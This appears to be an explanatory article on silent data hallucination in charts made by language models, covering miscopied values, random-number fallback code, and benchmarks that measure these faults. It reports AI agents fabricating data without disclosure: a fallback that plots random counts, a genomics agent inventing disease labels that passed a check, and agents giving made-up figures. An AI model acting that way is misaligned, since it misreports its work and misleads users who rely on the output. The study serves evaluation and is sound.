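# Silent data hallucination in generated charts: how language models plot false values and how evaluators detect them

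## How language models turn data into charts, and where values go wrong

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and produces new text one short piece, or token, at a time. It can make charts by writing plotting code, which is also text. A user uploads a spreadsheet or pastes a table into a chat, asks for a bar chart, and gets a picture back. Han, McNutt and Isaacs (2026) observe in *Where LLMs Fail with Visualization DSLs* that people increasingly inspect the finished chart without reading the code that produced it.

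Silent data hallucination occurs when a chart shows values that do not come from the user's data and nothing the user receives indicates this. "Hallucination" is the usual word for model output that the input does not support. The error is hard to see because a bar of the wrong height looks like any other bar. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models make charts from long documents, uses the term "hidden hallucinations" for mistakes in finding or calculating numbers that carry over into the chart without any visible sign.

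### Four clinics, three charts

Suppose four clinics report 12, 19, 7 and 15 infections, and someone asks for a bar chart. Here are three charts a system might return.

| | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Clinic 3 | Clinic 4 | Axis starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 12 | 19 | 7 | 15 | |
| Chart A | 12 | 19 | 7 | 15 | 5 |
| Chart B | 19 | 12 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Chart C | 14 | 18 | 9 | 13 | 0 |

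Chart A has a design fault. Its values are correct, but the shortened axis exaggerates the differences between the bars. Chart B contains substituted values, which are real or altered values plotted where other values belong. All four of its numbers are in the user's table, but two are plotted for the wrong clinic. The values in Chart C are fabricated, meaning they have no counterpart in the input. Charts B and C lack data fidelity, the match between the values a chart plots and the values in the data or correctly calculated from it.

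How a system produces a chart like Chart B or Chart C depends on the path the numbers take from the table to the picture. Four paths are common.

### The model copies the numbers into code

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives the table as text and writes the numbers into a short program. For the clinics, the line containing the data would be `infections = [12, 19, 7, 15]`. A plotting library (ready-made drawing code such as Python's Matplotlib) then draws whatever the list contains. Because the model writes out every value itself, any mistake it makes in that line appears in the chart.

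A model is unlikely to miscopy a list of four numbers, but errors are more likely in long lists. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) by giving them lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimals and asking for Python code containing every number. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs were perfect, and the strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, made no mistakes in any run. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect. On average, gpt-oss-120b reproduced 74% of the numbers in the 300-number lists and 36% in the 500-number lists.

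A model is less likely to copy a longer list perfectly, even if its accuracy per value stays the same. If it copies each value correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it copies all *N* correctly with probability *q*^*N*. At *q* = 0.999, that is 99.6% for four values and about 61% for 500. Haque and colleagues found a steeper decline because accuracy per number also dropped as the lists grew. A model has to infer which item comes next from the text so far, because it has no loop counter, and it can misidentify that item in a long run of similar digits.

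The test is harsher than ordinary charting, and it involved no plotting. Its numbers had 28 digits each, a rounded number counted as missing, and the models were much weaker than the strongest ones available in 2026. It does show that code can lose part of its data and still look correct. In a chart, some of these losses would cause an error. Matplotlib stops, for example, if a bar chart has four labels and three heights. But it gives no error if the model drops a clinic together with its label, or skips the 19 and fills the gap with a second 15.

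A model also can't copy numbers it hasn't seen, and systems cut long inputs. In comparison tests for their own charting system, Irger, Hugie and colleagues (2026, *Raiven*) pasted whole tables into the models' prompts but cut any file longer than 100,000 tokens. They also supplied a web address for each file so that the generated code could load the rest. Without that address, a model that must type out values from a cut table can plot the rows it has, tell the user that some are missing, or make up the missing values.

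The numbers also may not be in one table. In DEEPCHART, a task draws on an average of 318 data points scattered through scientific papers, company filings or market reports, and the text inputs average about 220,000 tokens. The model has to find each number before it can copy it, and a figure taken from the neighbouring year's column will plot as easily as the right one.

### The model writes code that reads the file

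The model can instead write a program that reads the user's file and plots the data. For some tasks, ChatGPT writes and runs Python in an environment that can use uploaded files, according to OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*. Because the program takes the values directly from the file, the model can't introduce errors by miscopying them.

The weak point moves to the moment of reading. A file may be missing, or in a format the code cannot parse (break up into usable values), or it may have a column named "Cases" where the program expects "infections". Left alone, the program would stop with an error message. But programmers often wrap risky steps in a handler that keeps the program going, and models write such handlers too:

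```python
clinics = ["Clinic 1", "Clinic 2", "Clinic 3", "Clinic 4"]

try:
    infections = pd.read_csv("infections.csv")["infections"]
except Exception:
    # reading failed: use sample data
    infections = np.random.randint(5, 21, size=4)

plt.bar(clinics, infections)
plt.title("Infections by clinic")
plt.savefig("chart.png")
```

Python first tries the lines under `try`. If anything goes wrong there, it jumps to the lines under `except`, which here draw four random whole numbers between 5 and 20. The rest of the program runs the same either way, so the chart still has the same title and the correct clinic names. Chart C is one of the many charts these random numbers could produce. Made-up data that a system uses when it cannot read the real data is called a synthetic fallback. Irger and colleagues saw this happen to visualization experts working with AI coding tools, one of whom received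 an artificial skull instead of the scan in the file.

Ordinary conditions can trigger the `except` branch. For example, ChatGPT's Python environment cannot make requests to the outside web, so a script that tries to download its data will fail, and the chart then depends on how the script handles the failure. Reading only part of the data can be as bad as reading none of it. OpenAI warns that a file may upload successfully but still be too large or too poorly structured for complete analysis, and that ChatGPT may not reliably extract exact values from scanned tables.

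A model that reads the source file correctly can still make mistakes in calculation. Many charts show derived values, such as means or ratios, that the program calculates from the source values before plotting, and an error at this step produces a false chart from correct data. *DEEPCHART* therefore scores the extraction of source values, the calculation of derived values and the drawing as separate stages. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published table in which the generated code marked one survey variable as missing for 93% of respondents. This shrank a regression to 37 people and reversed the sign of two results. A first attempt at one of the study's figures put the two data series on each other's axes and swapped their line styles, the same kind of error as in Chart B but on a larger scale. Later attempts did far better,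 and the best scored 95 out of 100. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) attributes similar problems in charts of official statistics to models that could not check their assumptions against the real data. The code ran, but it left empty values in place or plotted several regions together without combining their figures.

### The model writes a specification for a fixed program

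A chart specification is a short structured description: bars, clinics along the bottom, infections as height. A fixed program, the compiler or renderer, turns it into a picture in the same way every time. In Vega-Lite, a widely used specification language, the description also has to state where the data are, and Vega-Lite's *Data* page lists more than one way to do it:

```json
"data": {"values": [{"clinic": "Clinic 1", "infections": 12}, ...]}
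"data": {"url": "infections.csv"}
```

The choice between these two lines is the most important one in the specification. With `values`, the model writes out the numbers, so the same risks of miscopying and truncated tables apply. With `url`, the renderer fetches the numbers. Raiven's compiler goes furthest in separating the model from the data, since its model receives column names and types but no values.

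The remaining risk is that a model puts the right numbers in the wrong place. Han and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus write specifications in ten chart languages for 41 tasks. Of the 964 specifications that produced a picture, 548 failed at least one of eleven checks. This doesn't measure how often the charts showed false values, because the checks covered layout and style as well as data, and the tasks were deliberately awkward. In one failure, Gemini was asked for a circular chart of donations by month and channel. It typed the amounts into the arrays of the chart language Chart.js but put the channel names where Chart.js expects the name of a whole data series, so the legend listed months instead of channels. In another, GPT-5 charted a ferry's daily boardings with the right fields but did not specify the order of the days, so Vega-Lite sorted them alphabetically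 and the line ran from Friday to Monday to Saturday. Each number was still plotted above the correct day, so this was a design fault rather than a false value.

Compilers can also change values by inferring a column's type incorrectly. *Flint* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes charting software that reads a date written as the integer 20080101 as a count of seconds since the start of 1970. The software then plots 1 January 2008 as 21 August 1970 and the rest of 2008 within the next nineteen minutes. The model's only error may be leaving the column's type unstated. In Flint, a specification language that records what each column means, the model supplies the type and the compiler handles the rest. This helps as long as the model has understood the column.

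### An image model draws the chart

Text-to-image models don't use a plotting program. They produce the pixels directly from a prompt that contains the data and a description of the chart, without calculating the height of each bar from its value. The model draws both the bar and the digits above it to fit the prompt. *ArtChart* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors that can result: a bar of the wrong height, a false digit, or a correct value above the wrong category. The bar and its label can be wrong independently, so a chart of the clinics might print "12" over a bar drawn to 14.

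*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten image models on infographic prompts that included complete data tables. Another AI model then answered yes-or-no questions about the results. The best model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, passed 84% of the questions on whether all the data were present and 86% of those on whether sizes matched the numbers. Only 49% of its infographics passed every question. In one infographic, it drew 16 bubbles for 15 websites. The runners-up scored far lower, with OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 passing 38% and 48% of the same two kinds of question.

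Image models have since improved. By July 2026, Huang and colleagues had scored GPT-Image-2 at 8.35 out of 10 and Gemini 3 Pro Image at 6.31 for the proportions and order of their bars, slices and areas. The scoring allows small errors in proportion. In their own method, a Python program first draws a plain grey chart with the correct geometry, and the image model paints over it. With this guide and further training, their base model's score rose from 2.87 to 8.00.

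The IT division of Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, used Nano Banana Pro to turn its yearly statistics into a holiday card. According to the lab's *IT Holiday Infographic*, the first version left out some of the statistics. During later rounds of small edits, the text became garbled and the whole security section disappeared. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini's image generation may misinterpret complex data, and adds, "Always verify data-driven outputs."

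### When a false value is silent

A false value is silent if nothing the user receives discloses it, including the image, its title and caption, and any accompanying text. The fallback program above has a comment that mentions sample data, but someone who receives only `chart.png` won't see that comment or an entry in a server log. OpenAI sensibly advises users to review the generated code before relying on a result, but the substitution is still undisclosed if users have to find it themselves. A title such as "Simulated data: no access to infections.csv" would disclose it, though the chart would then be useless for its purpose.

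*GenoMAS* (2025), which describes AI agents that analyse genetic data, contains a borderline case. An agent could not read the patients' clinical details in a dataset on atherosclerosis, so under the comment "create a synthetic trait column" it wrote code that labelled a random 40% of the samples as disease cases. The resulting table passed an automatic check, and the system saved it as usable. The agent recorded in its notes that the clinical data were synthetic and for testing only, so the substitution is silent only to a scientist who plots the saved table without reading the notes. This was rare, occurring in only two datasets.

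The term "silent" implies nothing about intent, and silent hallucination also occurs outside charts. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined agents whose data source returned no rows and no error message. The agents hedged in most answers, but in 12% of cases they gave a made-up figure without disclosing that it was made up.

### Two neighbouring errors

Research on charts and hallucination often studies how models answer questions about existing charts, rather than how they generate new ones. *ChartHal* (2025) and *Losing the Plot* (2025) both test models on this task. In *Losing the Plot*, "value fabrication" means that a model reads a wrong number off a correct chart that somebody else made. Both reading and plotting errors can occur when an evaluator uses one model to inspect another model's chart, since the inspector can misread a correct chart.

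An undisclosed choice also differs from a false value, but the distinction is less clear. Suppose that the first clinic's 12 infections came in over four weeks, three in each. "Plot infections by clinic" could mean the total, 12, or the weekly mean, 3. Both numbers follow from the data. A system that plots the mean without disclosing the choice leaves the user badly informed, but the value is not invented. If the user asked for totals and the chart presents the 3 as a total, the 3 is a substituted value. Specifications make such choices easier to spot because the choice has to appear in writing. In Flint, a user who opens the specification can see whether it uses `avg(Users)` or `sum(Users)`.

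## What a wrong value does that a design fault does not

A reader who distrusts Chart A, the clinic chart whose axis starts at 5, can correct for this by reading the axis. The bar for Clinic 1 rises 7 units above the baseline and the bar for Clinic 3 rises 2, so Clinic 1 seems to have 3.5 times as many infections. Adding 5 to each gives 12 and 7, a ratio of about 1.7. Reading Chart C just as carefully gives 14, 18, 9 and 13, which are the values the program plotted but not the ones the clinics reported. Chart B likewise shows only the swapped values, 19 and 12.

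A plotting program draws any chart from the values it receives, and the user's table affects the picture only through those values. If the four clinics really had reported 14, 18, 9 and 13, their faithful chart would be identical to Chart C, pixel for pixel. Someone who sees only the picture has to judge both charts the same way, and so either accepts a false chart or rejects a faithful one. A more careful viewer or a more capable model would not help, because the pictures do not differ.

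### Faithful drawing as algebra

A formal account of what makes a chart faithful comes from Kindlmann and Scheidegger (2014), in *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design*. They separate three things: the data, the form in which a computer stores the data, and the picture. A mapping *r* takes data to a stored form, and a drawing method *v* takes the stored form to a picture. They connect changes in the data (*α*) with changes in the picture (*ω*) through one equation, in which ∘ means "after" and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are two ways of storing data:

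*v* ∘ *r*₂ ∘ *α* = *ω* ∘ *v* ∘ *r*₁

On the left, someone changes the data and then draws them, while on the right, someone draws the original data and then changes the picture. If *α* adds three infections to Clinic 1, then in a good bar chart *ω* makes Clinic 1's bar three units taller and leaves the others unchanged.

Kindlmann and Scheidegger derive three principles from the equation. The first is that storing the same data differently should not change the picture. They call a failure of this principle a "hallucinator", a term that has nothing to do with language models. Their example is a bar chart of countries that gives a different impression when the countries are listed in another order. The second principle is that different data should give different pictures. A failure of this one is a "confuser", a change in the data that the viewer cannot see. The third is that important changes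 in the data should produce noticeable changes in the picture, and noticeable changes in the picture should reflect important changes in the data.

The drawing method behind Chart C can satisfy all three principles. It drew 14, 18, 9 and 13 correctly, and it would have drawn 12, 19, 7 and 15 just as well. The error happened earlier, when the system stored numbers that did not represent the user's data. For Kindlmann and Scheidegger, deciding what counts as data, and what counts as a representation of them, is in a sense outside their principles. Silent data hallucination is a failure of *r*, which their theory assumes is correct.

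The equation becomes more useful if *v* ∘ *r* stands for the whole system, from the user's table to the finished chart. For example, one program plots random numbers when it cannot read `infections.csv`. While the file stays unreadable, changing its counts does not affect the chart, so every such change is a confuser. The chart also differs from run to run although the table is the same. A checker could find both problems by editing the table and running the system again, but not by studying a single chart.

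Some design faults create confusers, and readers cannot undo these faults because the chart has lost information. Kindlmann and Scheidegger describe a temperature map whose colour legend has no numbers. Adding ten degrees everywhere would leave the map unchanged, so nobody can read the temperatures from it. Chart A would have the same problem without the numbers on its axis, because its bars have heights of 7, 14, 2 and 10 and would look the same as an ordinary chart of clinics with those numbers of infections. But most familiar design faults, such as a shortened or upside-down axis, leave the values legible to anyone who checks the scale.

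### Mirages

In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) define a mirage as a chart that seems at first reading to support some message from the data, when a closer look at the chart, the data or the analysis would undermine that message. They call mirages "silent but significant failures". The definition excludes charts that fail to appear or are visibly broken, because these don't mislead anyone.

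One of their examples is a two-bar chart in which average sales of Y exceed those of X. They show four datasets that all produce this chart. In one, a single extreme value creates the difference. In another, the cause is a repeated value that may be a mistake, and in a third, the sample is too small to support any conclusion. Another example uses real statistics on energy use by country. A line chart of the world total falls sharply in 2012, while a chart of the average rises sharply. Neither movement is real, because most countries had no figure for 2012, and those that did were members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy than the rest.

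Hallucinated values are therefore not the only silent faults. The energy charts plot correct calculations from a real file, yet even a careful reader can't find the fault in the picture. The reader can find it by opening the file and counting the rows. Charts B and C are also mirages if "the data" means the clinics' own table, and opening that table exposes them. Of the three clinic charts, a reader can correct only Chart A by looking more closely at the picture.

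McNutt and colleagues propose automated tests for conclusions that are too fragile to trust, but these tests would not catch the invented values in Chart C. Their program takes a chart specification and its data, makes a small change to one of them, and checks whether the chart responds as it should. One test repeatedly resamples the rows behind each bar and checks whether the bars keep their order. In simulations with 600 datasets, the tests generally had larger effects as the researchers made the data less reliable. But the tests start from the data attached to the chart, so if a model has typed 14, 18, 9 and 13 into the specification, the program will treat those numbers as the data. Chart C would pass the resampling test trivially, because each bar stands for one row and resampling a single row returns the same row.

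### Readers often fail to undo a design fault

Experiments show that readers of misleading charts often don't recover the information they could. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that browse a website, look at a chart on a dashboard and submit a decision through a form. They built 140 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the chart was clean or misleading. Human reviewers kept a misleading chart only if the right judgment was still recoverable from it. The average success rate of thirteen agents nevertheless fell from 77.4% with clean charts to 43.2% with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the misleading charts, but its success rate still fell from 85.0% to 54.3%.

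When given misleading charts, agents failed 689 tasks that they had solved with clean charts, and in 616 of these they chose the option that the chart's design favoured. Across six models, a general warning raised success on misleading charts only from 40.8% to 45.6%, still well below the 76.4% on clean charts.

Poor chart reading is an unlikely explanation. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash beat human scores on a test of reading values and trends from charts. All three did poorly when asked, in neutral terms, to identify misleading elements, so they could read an axis without reliably noticing when it mattered. In one of the runs that Li and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater as the answer, then listed surface water at 41.2% and groundwater at 29.8%, and changed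 its selection based on evidence it had from the start.

A system can make this kind of correction routinely. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, made 1,600 charts in pairs, each pair showing the same data once faithfully and once misleadingly. They then had models extract structured information from each chart before answering a question about it. With this step, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for how far the misleading design shifted its answers fell from 0.099 to 0.024, and most of the other models also improved. The method works because the misleading charts still contain the right values. Given Chart C, it would correctly extract the plotted values, 14, 18, 9 and 13, and answer from those.

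In *ChartAttack* (2026), Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues had a model alter the design of charts, leaving the data intact, so that readers would answer a particular question wrongly. They report that the altered charts reduced the accuracy of both human readers and AI models. They deliberately excluded changes to the values themselves because checking those would require the original table or outside evidence. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) reports that people often go on relying on what a chart first suggested even after someone has published a clear correction.

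### False values that give themselves away

Some false charts don't look like a faithful chart of any data, although the argument also assumes that they all do. A pie chart whose slices add up to 112% cannot be right, and neither can a bar showing 14.5 infected patients. A year of daily counts that follows a perfectly smooth curve is suspicious, because real counts vary from day to day. An image model's chart may also have a label that contradicts the bar beneath it. *Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) lists this mismatch among the faults that make a chart misleading.

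Bayes' rule shows how much such clues are worth:

odds that the chart is false, after seeing it = odds before × P(picture | false values) ÷ P(picture | correct values)

For the pie chart, the last probability is close to zero, so the odds become overwhelming. For Chart C, the two probabilities are about equal, because 14, 18, 9 and 13 are as believable as the true counts, so seeing the chart does not change the odds. The fallback program chooses each clinic's count from 16 whole numbers, so it can draw 65,536 different charts, all with plausible counts, and about one run in 65,536 would draw the correct one.

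Knowing something about the source data can help a user catch errors, but only those that conflict with what the user knows. A user who remembers that the clinics' true total is 53 can tell that Chart C is wrong, because its bars add up to 54. The same check misses the error in Chart B, because swapping two values leaves the total unchanged. A nurse at Clinic 2 might catch that swap from memory.

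Readers can also detect a false value without being able to correct it. They can tell from the pie chart's slices that at least one is wrong, but not which one or by how much. The total of 54 shows only that the four true counts don't match the bars. With Chart A, readers can use the axis both to detect the fault and to correct for it.

### Which error does more damage

Design faults can still mislead readers. *MisVisFix* (2025) summarises studies that found even subtle choices, such as a shortened axis, change how people interpret the data.

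Which error does more damage depends on the decision. Suppose a health officer sends a team to the clinic with the most infections. Charts A and C both correctly point to Clinic 2, while Chart B points to Clinic 1. But suppose the officer orders an investigation whenever the highest count is more than three times the lowest. The true ratio is 19 to 7, or about 2.7, so no investigation is needed. Chart A plots the real data, but an officer who compares its bars by eye sees a ratio of 7 to 1 and orders an investigation anyway. Chart C shows invented counts of 18 and 9, a ratio of 2, so the officer makes the right decision by luck.

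The remaining difference is that a reader who thinks to check can correct a design fault like the one in Chart A from the chart alone, but cannot correct a false value that way. The chart gives reason to suspect a false value only when the value is implausible. Otherwise, a checker needs the source data, or a reliable record of how the plotted values came from it, to detect the error.

### A fabricated panel that worked like a real one

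If false evidence looks like real evidence, a reader without the source should respond to both in the same way. Aggarwal (2026) tested something close to this in an August 2026 experiment on AI agents, *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, though with panels of text and numbers rather than charts. Aggarwal asked twelve models, each acting as an analyst's assistant, whether an asset's price would be higher on a set future date. Over such short periods, the answer is close to a coin flip. Each model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal treated declining as the right choice and counted any answer as a commitment.

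The models saw panels for 24 combinations of asset and date. The full panel contained current and past prices, a label for the state of the market, and six technical indicators, statistics that traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes. In the wholly fabricated version, everything except the asset's name came from a different date. Aggarwal adjusted the numbers to agree with one another so no arithmetic check could expose them.

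| Panel | Share of decisions in which the model committed |
|---|---|
| Reduced panel (baseline) | 24.5% |
| Full panel, all real | 37.6% |
| Full panel, only the six indicators false | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number false | 36.8% |

The real panel raised commitment by 13.16 percentage points over the baseline, and the wholly fabricated panel raised it by 12.33. The difference was 0.83 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.51 points lower for the fabricated panel to 2.66 points higher. This interval is within the 5-point margin that Aggarwal used for treating two rates as equivalent. According to the methods section, the baseline still included prices, a seven-day change and two indicators, although Aggarwal describes it as having no panel. Both increases therefore measure the effect of a fuller display.

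The models also differed widely from the averages. Most of the effect comes from three Claude models, which committed in 1.4% of baseline decisions and in 40.3% with either full panel. Four models never committed, three nearly always did, and two responded weakly. The close match is therefore partly due to models that no panel affected. For the Claude models alone, the data are compatible with a difference of up to 11 points in either direction.

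The questions were unpredictable, so even the real panel gave the models no good reason to commit. The experiment shows that some agents act on a chart because it looks like evidence, but it can't show how often a false chart would cause a wrong decision when the correct data would have settled the question.

Visible errors, by contrast, made the models much less likely to commit. In a related test with 40 cases, the twelve models committed 54.0% of the time when they saw a full panel for the right asset. When the panel plainly belonged to a different asset, they committed 3.5% of the time, less often than when they saw no data at all.

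## Benchmarks in which people compare the chart with the input

A checker with the user's file can catch a false value that looks plausible in the chart. Benchmarks can measure how often systems plot such values by setting many tasks and having people compare each chart with its data. In April 2026, Irger and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind for their charting system, Raiven. In Raiven, a model describes the chart and a fixed program draws it from the file.

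### The tasks and the data

The benchmark has 100 prompts. Forty require charts, maps or networks based on tables, 30 require pictures of scientific data such as a CT scan or a simulated fluid, and 30 require both kinds side by side. They range in difficulty from a single picture of a skull to nine views on one page. Each prompt and its file together specify what the chart should show, so a wrong chart can't be blamed on a vague request.

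Irger and colleagues gave every prompt once to ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Raiven, which ran on the older ChatGPT 5.2. Each system had to return a working web page without repairs or follow-up questions. The three general-purpose models received the tables themselves, except for the few that were too long. For the scans, they received only a header listing the variables and dimensions. Raiven's model received names, data types and file locations.

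The paper gives two different accounts of how the general-purpose models were supposed to handle the files. According to the main text, they were told to load the data from web addresses when the page opens. According to the prompt printed in the appendix, they were to load only the scans this way and write all tables into the page instead of fetching them. The difference matters because a model can miscopy a table only if it types it out.

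Some tables were also too long for Claude to type out. One lists about 74,300 stars, and Claude's replies were limited to 32,768 tokens. All three graders still gave full marks to three linked charts that Claude made from this table. Either Claude's code fetched the file after all, or the charts showed only part of the table.

### Five yes-or-no questions for each view

Three people graded every page. They scored each requested view, meaning one chart or 3D scene, on five criteria worth 1 or 0:

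- *V*, presence: the page has a space for the view.
- *M*, mark: the view contains the right kind of picture, such as bars for a bar chart.
- *E*, encoding: the right variables appear on the right axes, in the requested colours.
- *H*, data hallucination: the view uses the original data. A 1 means that it passes.
- *L*, linking: views respond to one another if the prompt asked for this. If it didn't, the view gets a 1 automatically.

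The score is called VMPC, for Visualization Multi-view Prompt Compliance. For a page with *N* requested views,

VMPC = *X* × (sum of *V* + *M* + *E* + *H* + *L* over all views) ÷ 5*N*

where *X* is 1 if the page runs and shows at least one view, and 0 otherwise.

The hallucination rule is stated most fully in the instructions for a model judge that Irger and colleagues used to check the human grades. A view fails if its data come from the wrong source or are made up. It also fails if its code contains a synthetic fallback, even when the code also names the correct file. Read literally, this rule would fail the clinic program that falls back on random numbers, even when the program reads `infections.csv` successfully. If the human graders also applied the rule literally, some of the pages they counted as hallucinated may have shown real data.

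An empty view passes, on the reasoning that a view with no data can't show false data. Prompt 73, for example, asks for a pink surface drawn from a CT scan of a head and a pink histogram of the scan's intensities. Gemini's page had two faint outlines, one with a message that a 3D model was loading, but no data ever appeared in either. Two of the three graders accepted the outlines as views, so *V* averages 0.67 for each. All three gave 0 for *M* and *E*, and 1 for *H* and *L*. Each view therefore gets 0.67 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.67 points, and the empty page scores 5.33 ÷ 10 = 0.53.

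The individual grades were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The grader who gave 0.4 judged both views absent but still passed them on hallucination. Under the model judge's instructions, an absent view scores 0 on hallucination, which would have lowered that grade to 0.2. The outlines also made a large difference. When ChatGPT answered another prompt with a loading message on a blank screen, the graders judged that the page had not run and gave it 0.

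### How often the systems plotted false data

| System | Pages that ran | Pages with hallucinated data | 95% range for that rate | Average VMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 4% | 2–10% | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT 5.4 | 86% | 2% | 1–7% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 2% | 1–7% | 0.71 |
| Raiven | 100% | 0% | 0–4% | 0.99 |

The 95% ranges are Wilson intervals, which are not in the paper. They are a standard estimate of the underlying rates compatible with a count, here 4, 2, 2 or 0 pages in 100. They overlap too much for the benchmark to rank the three general-purpose models on hallucination. Even the gap between Claude and Raiven could be due to chance. If four false pages fell at random among the 200 from these two systems, all four would be Claude's about 6% of the time. The stronger reason to expect zero false pages from Raiven is that its model never handles the values.

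The rates also depend on which pages are counted. Pages that never ran could not show false data, and excluding them raises Claude's rate from 4% to 5%. Pages that ran but stayed empty should be excluded too. Their number is hard to establish, but it may be large for the scientific prompts. On nine of the 30 scientific prompts, all three graders gave ChatGPT exactly 0.6, the score for an empty view. Real data drawn with the wrong marks and the wrong encoding also scores 0.6, so one cannot tell from the totals alone how many of the nine were empty.

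Most of the gap in VMPC comes from the scientific prompts, where only 51% to 67% of the general-purpose models' pages ran. The main difficulty was a file format for 3D scans, and in Raiven's user study the same format led to fabricated data. On the 40 prompts that used only tables, maps and networks, ChatGPT and Gemini both averaged 0.97, and Raiven averaged 0.99. The overall averages are therefore of little use to someone who wants a bar chart from a spreadsheet.

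Raiven's charts had errors too. Its compiler sorted time steps alphabetically, so t10 to t19 came between t1 and t2. It also plots empty and zero values unchanged, which can mislead viewers even though every value comes from the file.

### Invented data cost a fifth of the score

Suppose a system makes up every value in one requested chart but gets everything else right, including the marks, axes and colours. It would earn 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4 points out of 5, a VMPC of 0.80, which is higher than the average of any general-purpose model in the benchmark. Irger and colleagues do not report this case, but the score follows from their formula.

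Since all five criteria have equal weight, a faithful histogram in blue instead of the requested pink would also score 0.80. The penalty is smaller if only part of a page is false. On a page with nine views, inventing all the data in one of them lowers the score by 1/45, from 1.00 to 0.98. A system that answered every prompt with empty frames could have a hallucination rate of 0% and a VMPC of 0.60 on prompts that ask for no linking.

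Hallucination explains little of the difference between the systems' average VMPC scores. Four hallucinated pages in 100, each losing at most 0.2, can lower Claude's average by no more than 0.008, but Claude trails Raiven by 0.31. The separate hallucination rates, not VMPC, are the right measure for readers interested in data fidelity.

### How closely the graders looked

The hallucination question is mainly about where the data came from, and a grader can answer it without comparing every point. In the worked example for prompt 73, Raiven's histogram passes because its shape and range are consistent with the file's 15,000 intensities. This check would catch a histogram of random numbers with the wrong shape. It would probably miss a few altered intensities, because they would barely change the bars. It would also miss the swap in Chart B, which leaves the range unchanged. The benchmark's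 rates are therefore best read as how often models replace the data wholesale, and they exclude an unknown number of smaller errors.

The three graders co-wrote the paper, so they were judging their own system against its competitors. Irger and colleagues disclose this and offer two checks. The graders' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs. Both figures are for the whole VMPC score, so neither shows whether the graders agreed about hallucination.

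The overall alpha of 0.93 reveals little about how well the graders agreed on hallucination. Suppose two graders mark 100 single-view charts. They agree that 30 fail to run and that the other 70 have no faults except possibly false data. Each grader then fails four of the 70 for hallucination, but not the same four, and no chart is failed by both. Alpha for the total scores is 0.99, because eight disagreements of 0.2 are small compared with the gap between 0 and 1. Alpha for the hallucination question alone, among the 70 charts that ran, is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The real graders may have agreed on hallucination much better than this.

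The graders sometimes disagreed completely. For one page Claude made with four views of a fluid simulation, two graders gave 1.0 and the third gave 0.

Authors who share a rubric may also agree with one another more than outsiders would. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific data analysis and visualization, found that over 21 cases human experts agreed with one another less than model judges did. It suggests that experts may legitimately differ in background, experience and taste. Those differences matter more for judging a picture's quality than for judging whether its data are real, which is another reason to report agreement on hallucination separately.

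### Twenty-two questions about official statistics

*Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, published in October 2025, assessed each chart with 22 yes-or-no questions: eight about its appearance, seven about its code and seven about its data. People answered all the questions, but the paper doesn't report how many graders there were or how often they agreed. Eight basic models and three improved set-ups made the charts in response to 25 requests for figures from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. The improved set-ups were o1-High with added design advice, Claude 3.7 with a loop for revising its own charts, and Claude 3.7 with both the loop and the advice.

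The seven data questions cover the chart type, the columns, the filters, the aggregation (how the code combines rows), the subset of data, the handling of empty values, and whether the chart covers the whole request. None checks whether the plotted values match the table. The closest question, in the code category, is about "hardcoding", which means typing numbers into the program instead of using the data supplied. The paper singles out Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for this fault. A "no" on the hardcoding question lowers a chart's code score from 10 to 8.6 but does not change its data score.

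The basic models' data scores ranged from 4.86 out of 10 for Llama 3.1 to 7.37 for o1-High, and all of them scored lower on data than on code or appearance. Claude 3.7 reached 9.43 when it could run its code, look at the chart and revise it. All these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the scores are more useful for showing what kinds of errors occur than for showing how often they occur now.

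One request was for the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in the Caribbean Netherlands. Claude 3.5 averaged all the regions into one result and scored 5 out of 7 on the data questions. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 grouped the births by year instead of by region, and each scored 3. All three models chose or combined real numbers incorrectly. Low data scores mostly reflect mistakes of this kind, so they don't measure how often models fabricate data.

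Yes-or-no questions also require judgment. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 made the same grouping mistake, but only Llama 3.1 passed the question on aggregation.

The models could also receive the wrong table. A search program chose one for each request, and its first choice was the intended table only 36% of the time. According to the paper, most of the others were good alternatives with the same or similar data. Still, a model could plot its table faithfully and give the user figures for something else. The checklist has no question directly about whether the table was the right one.

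### The effort of checking

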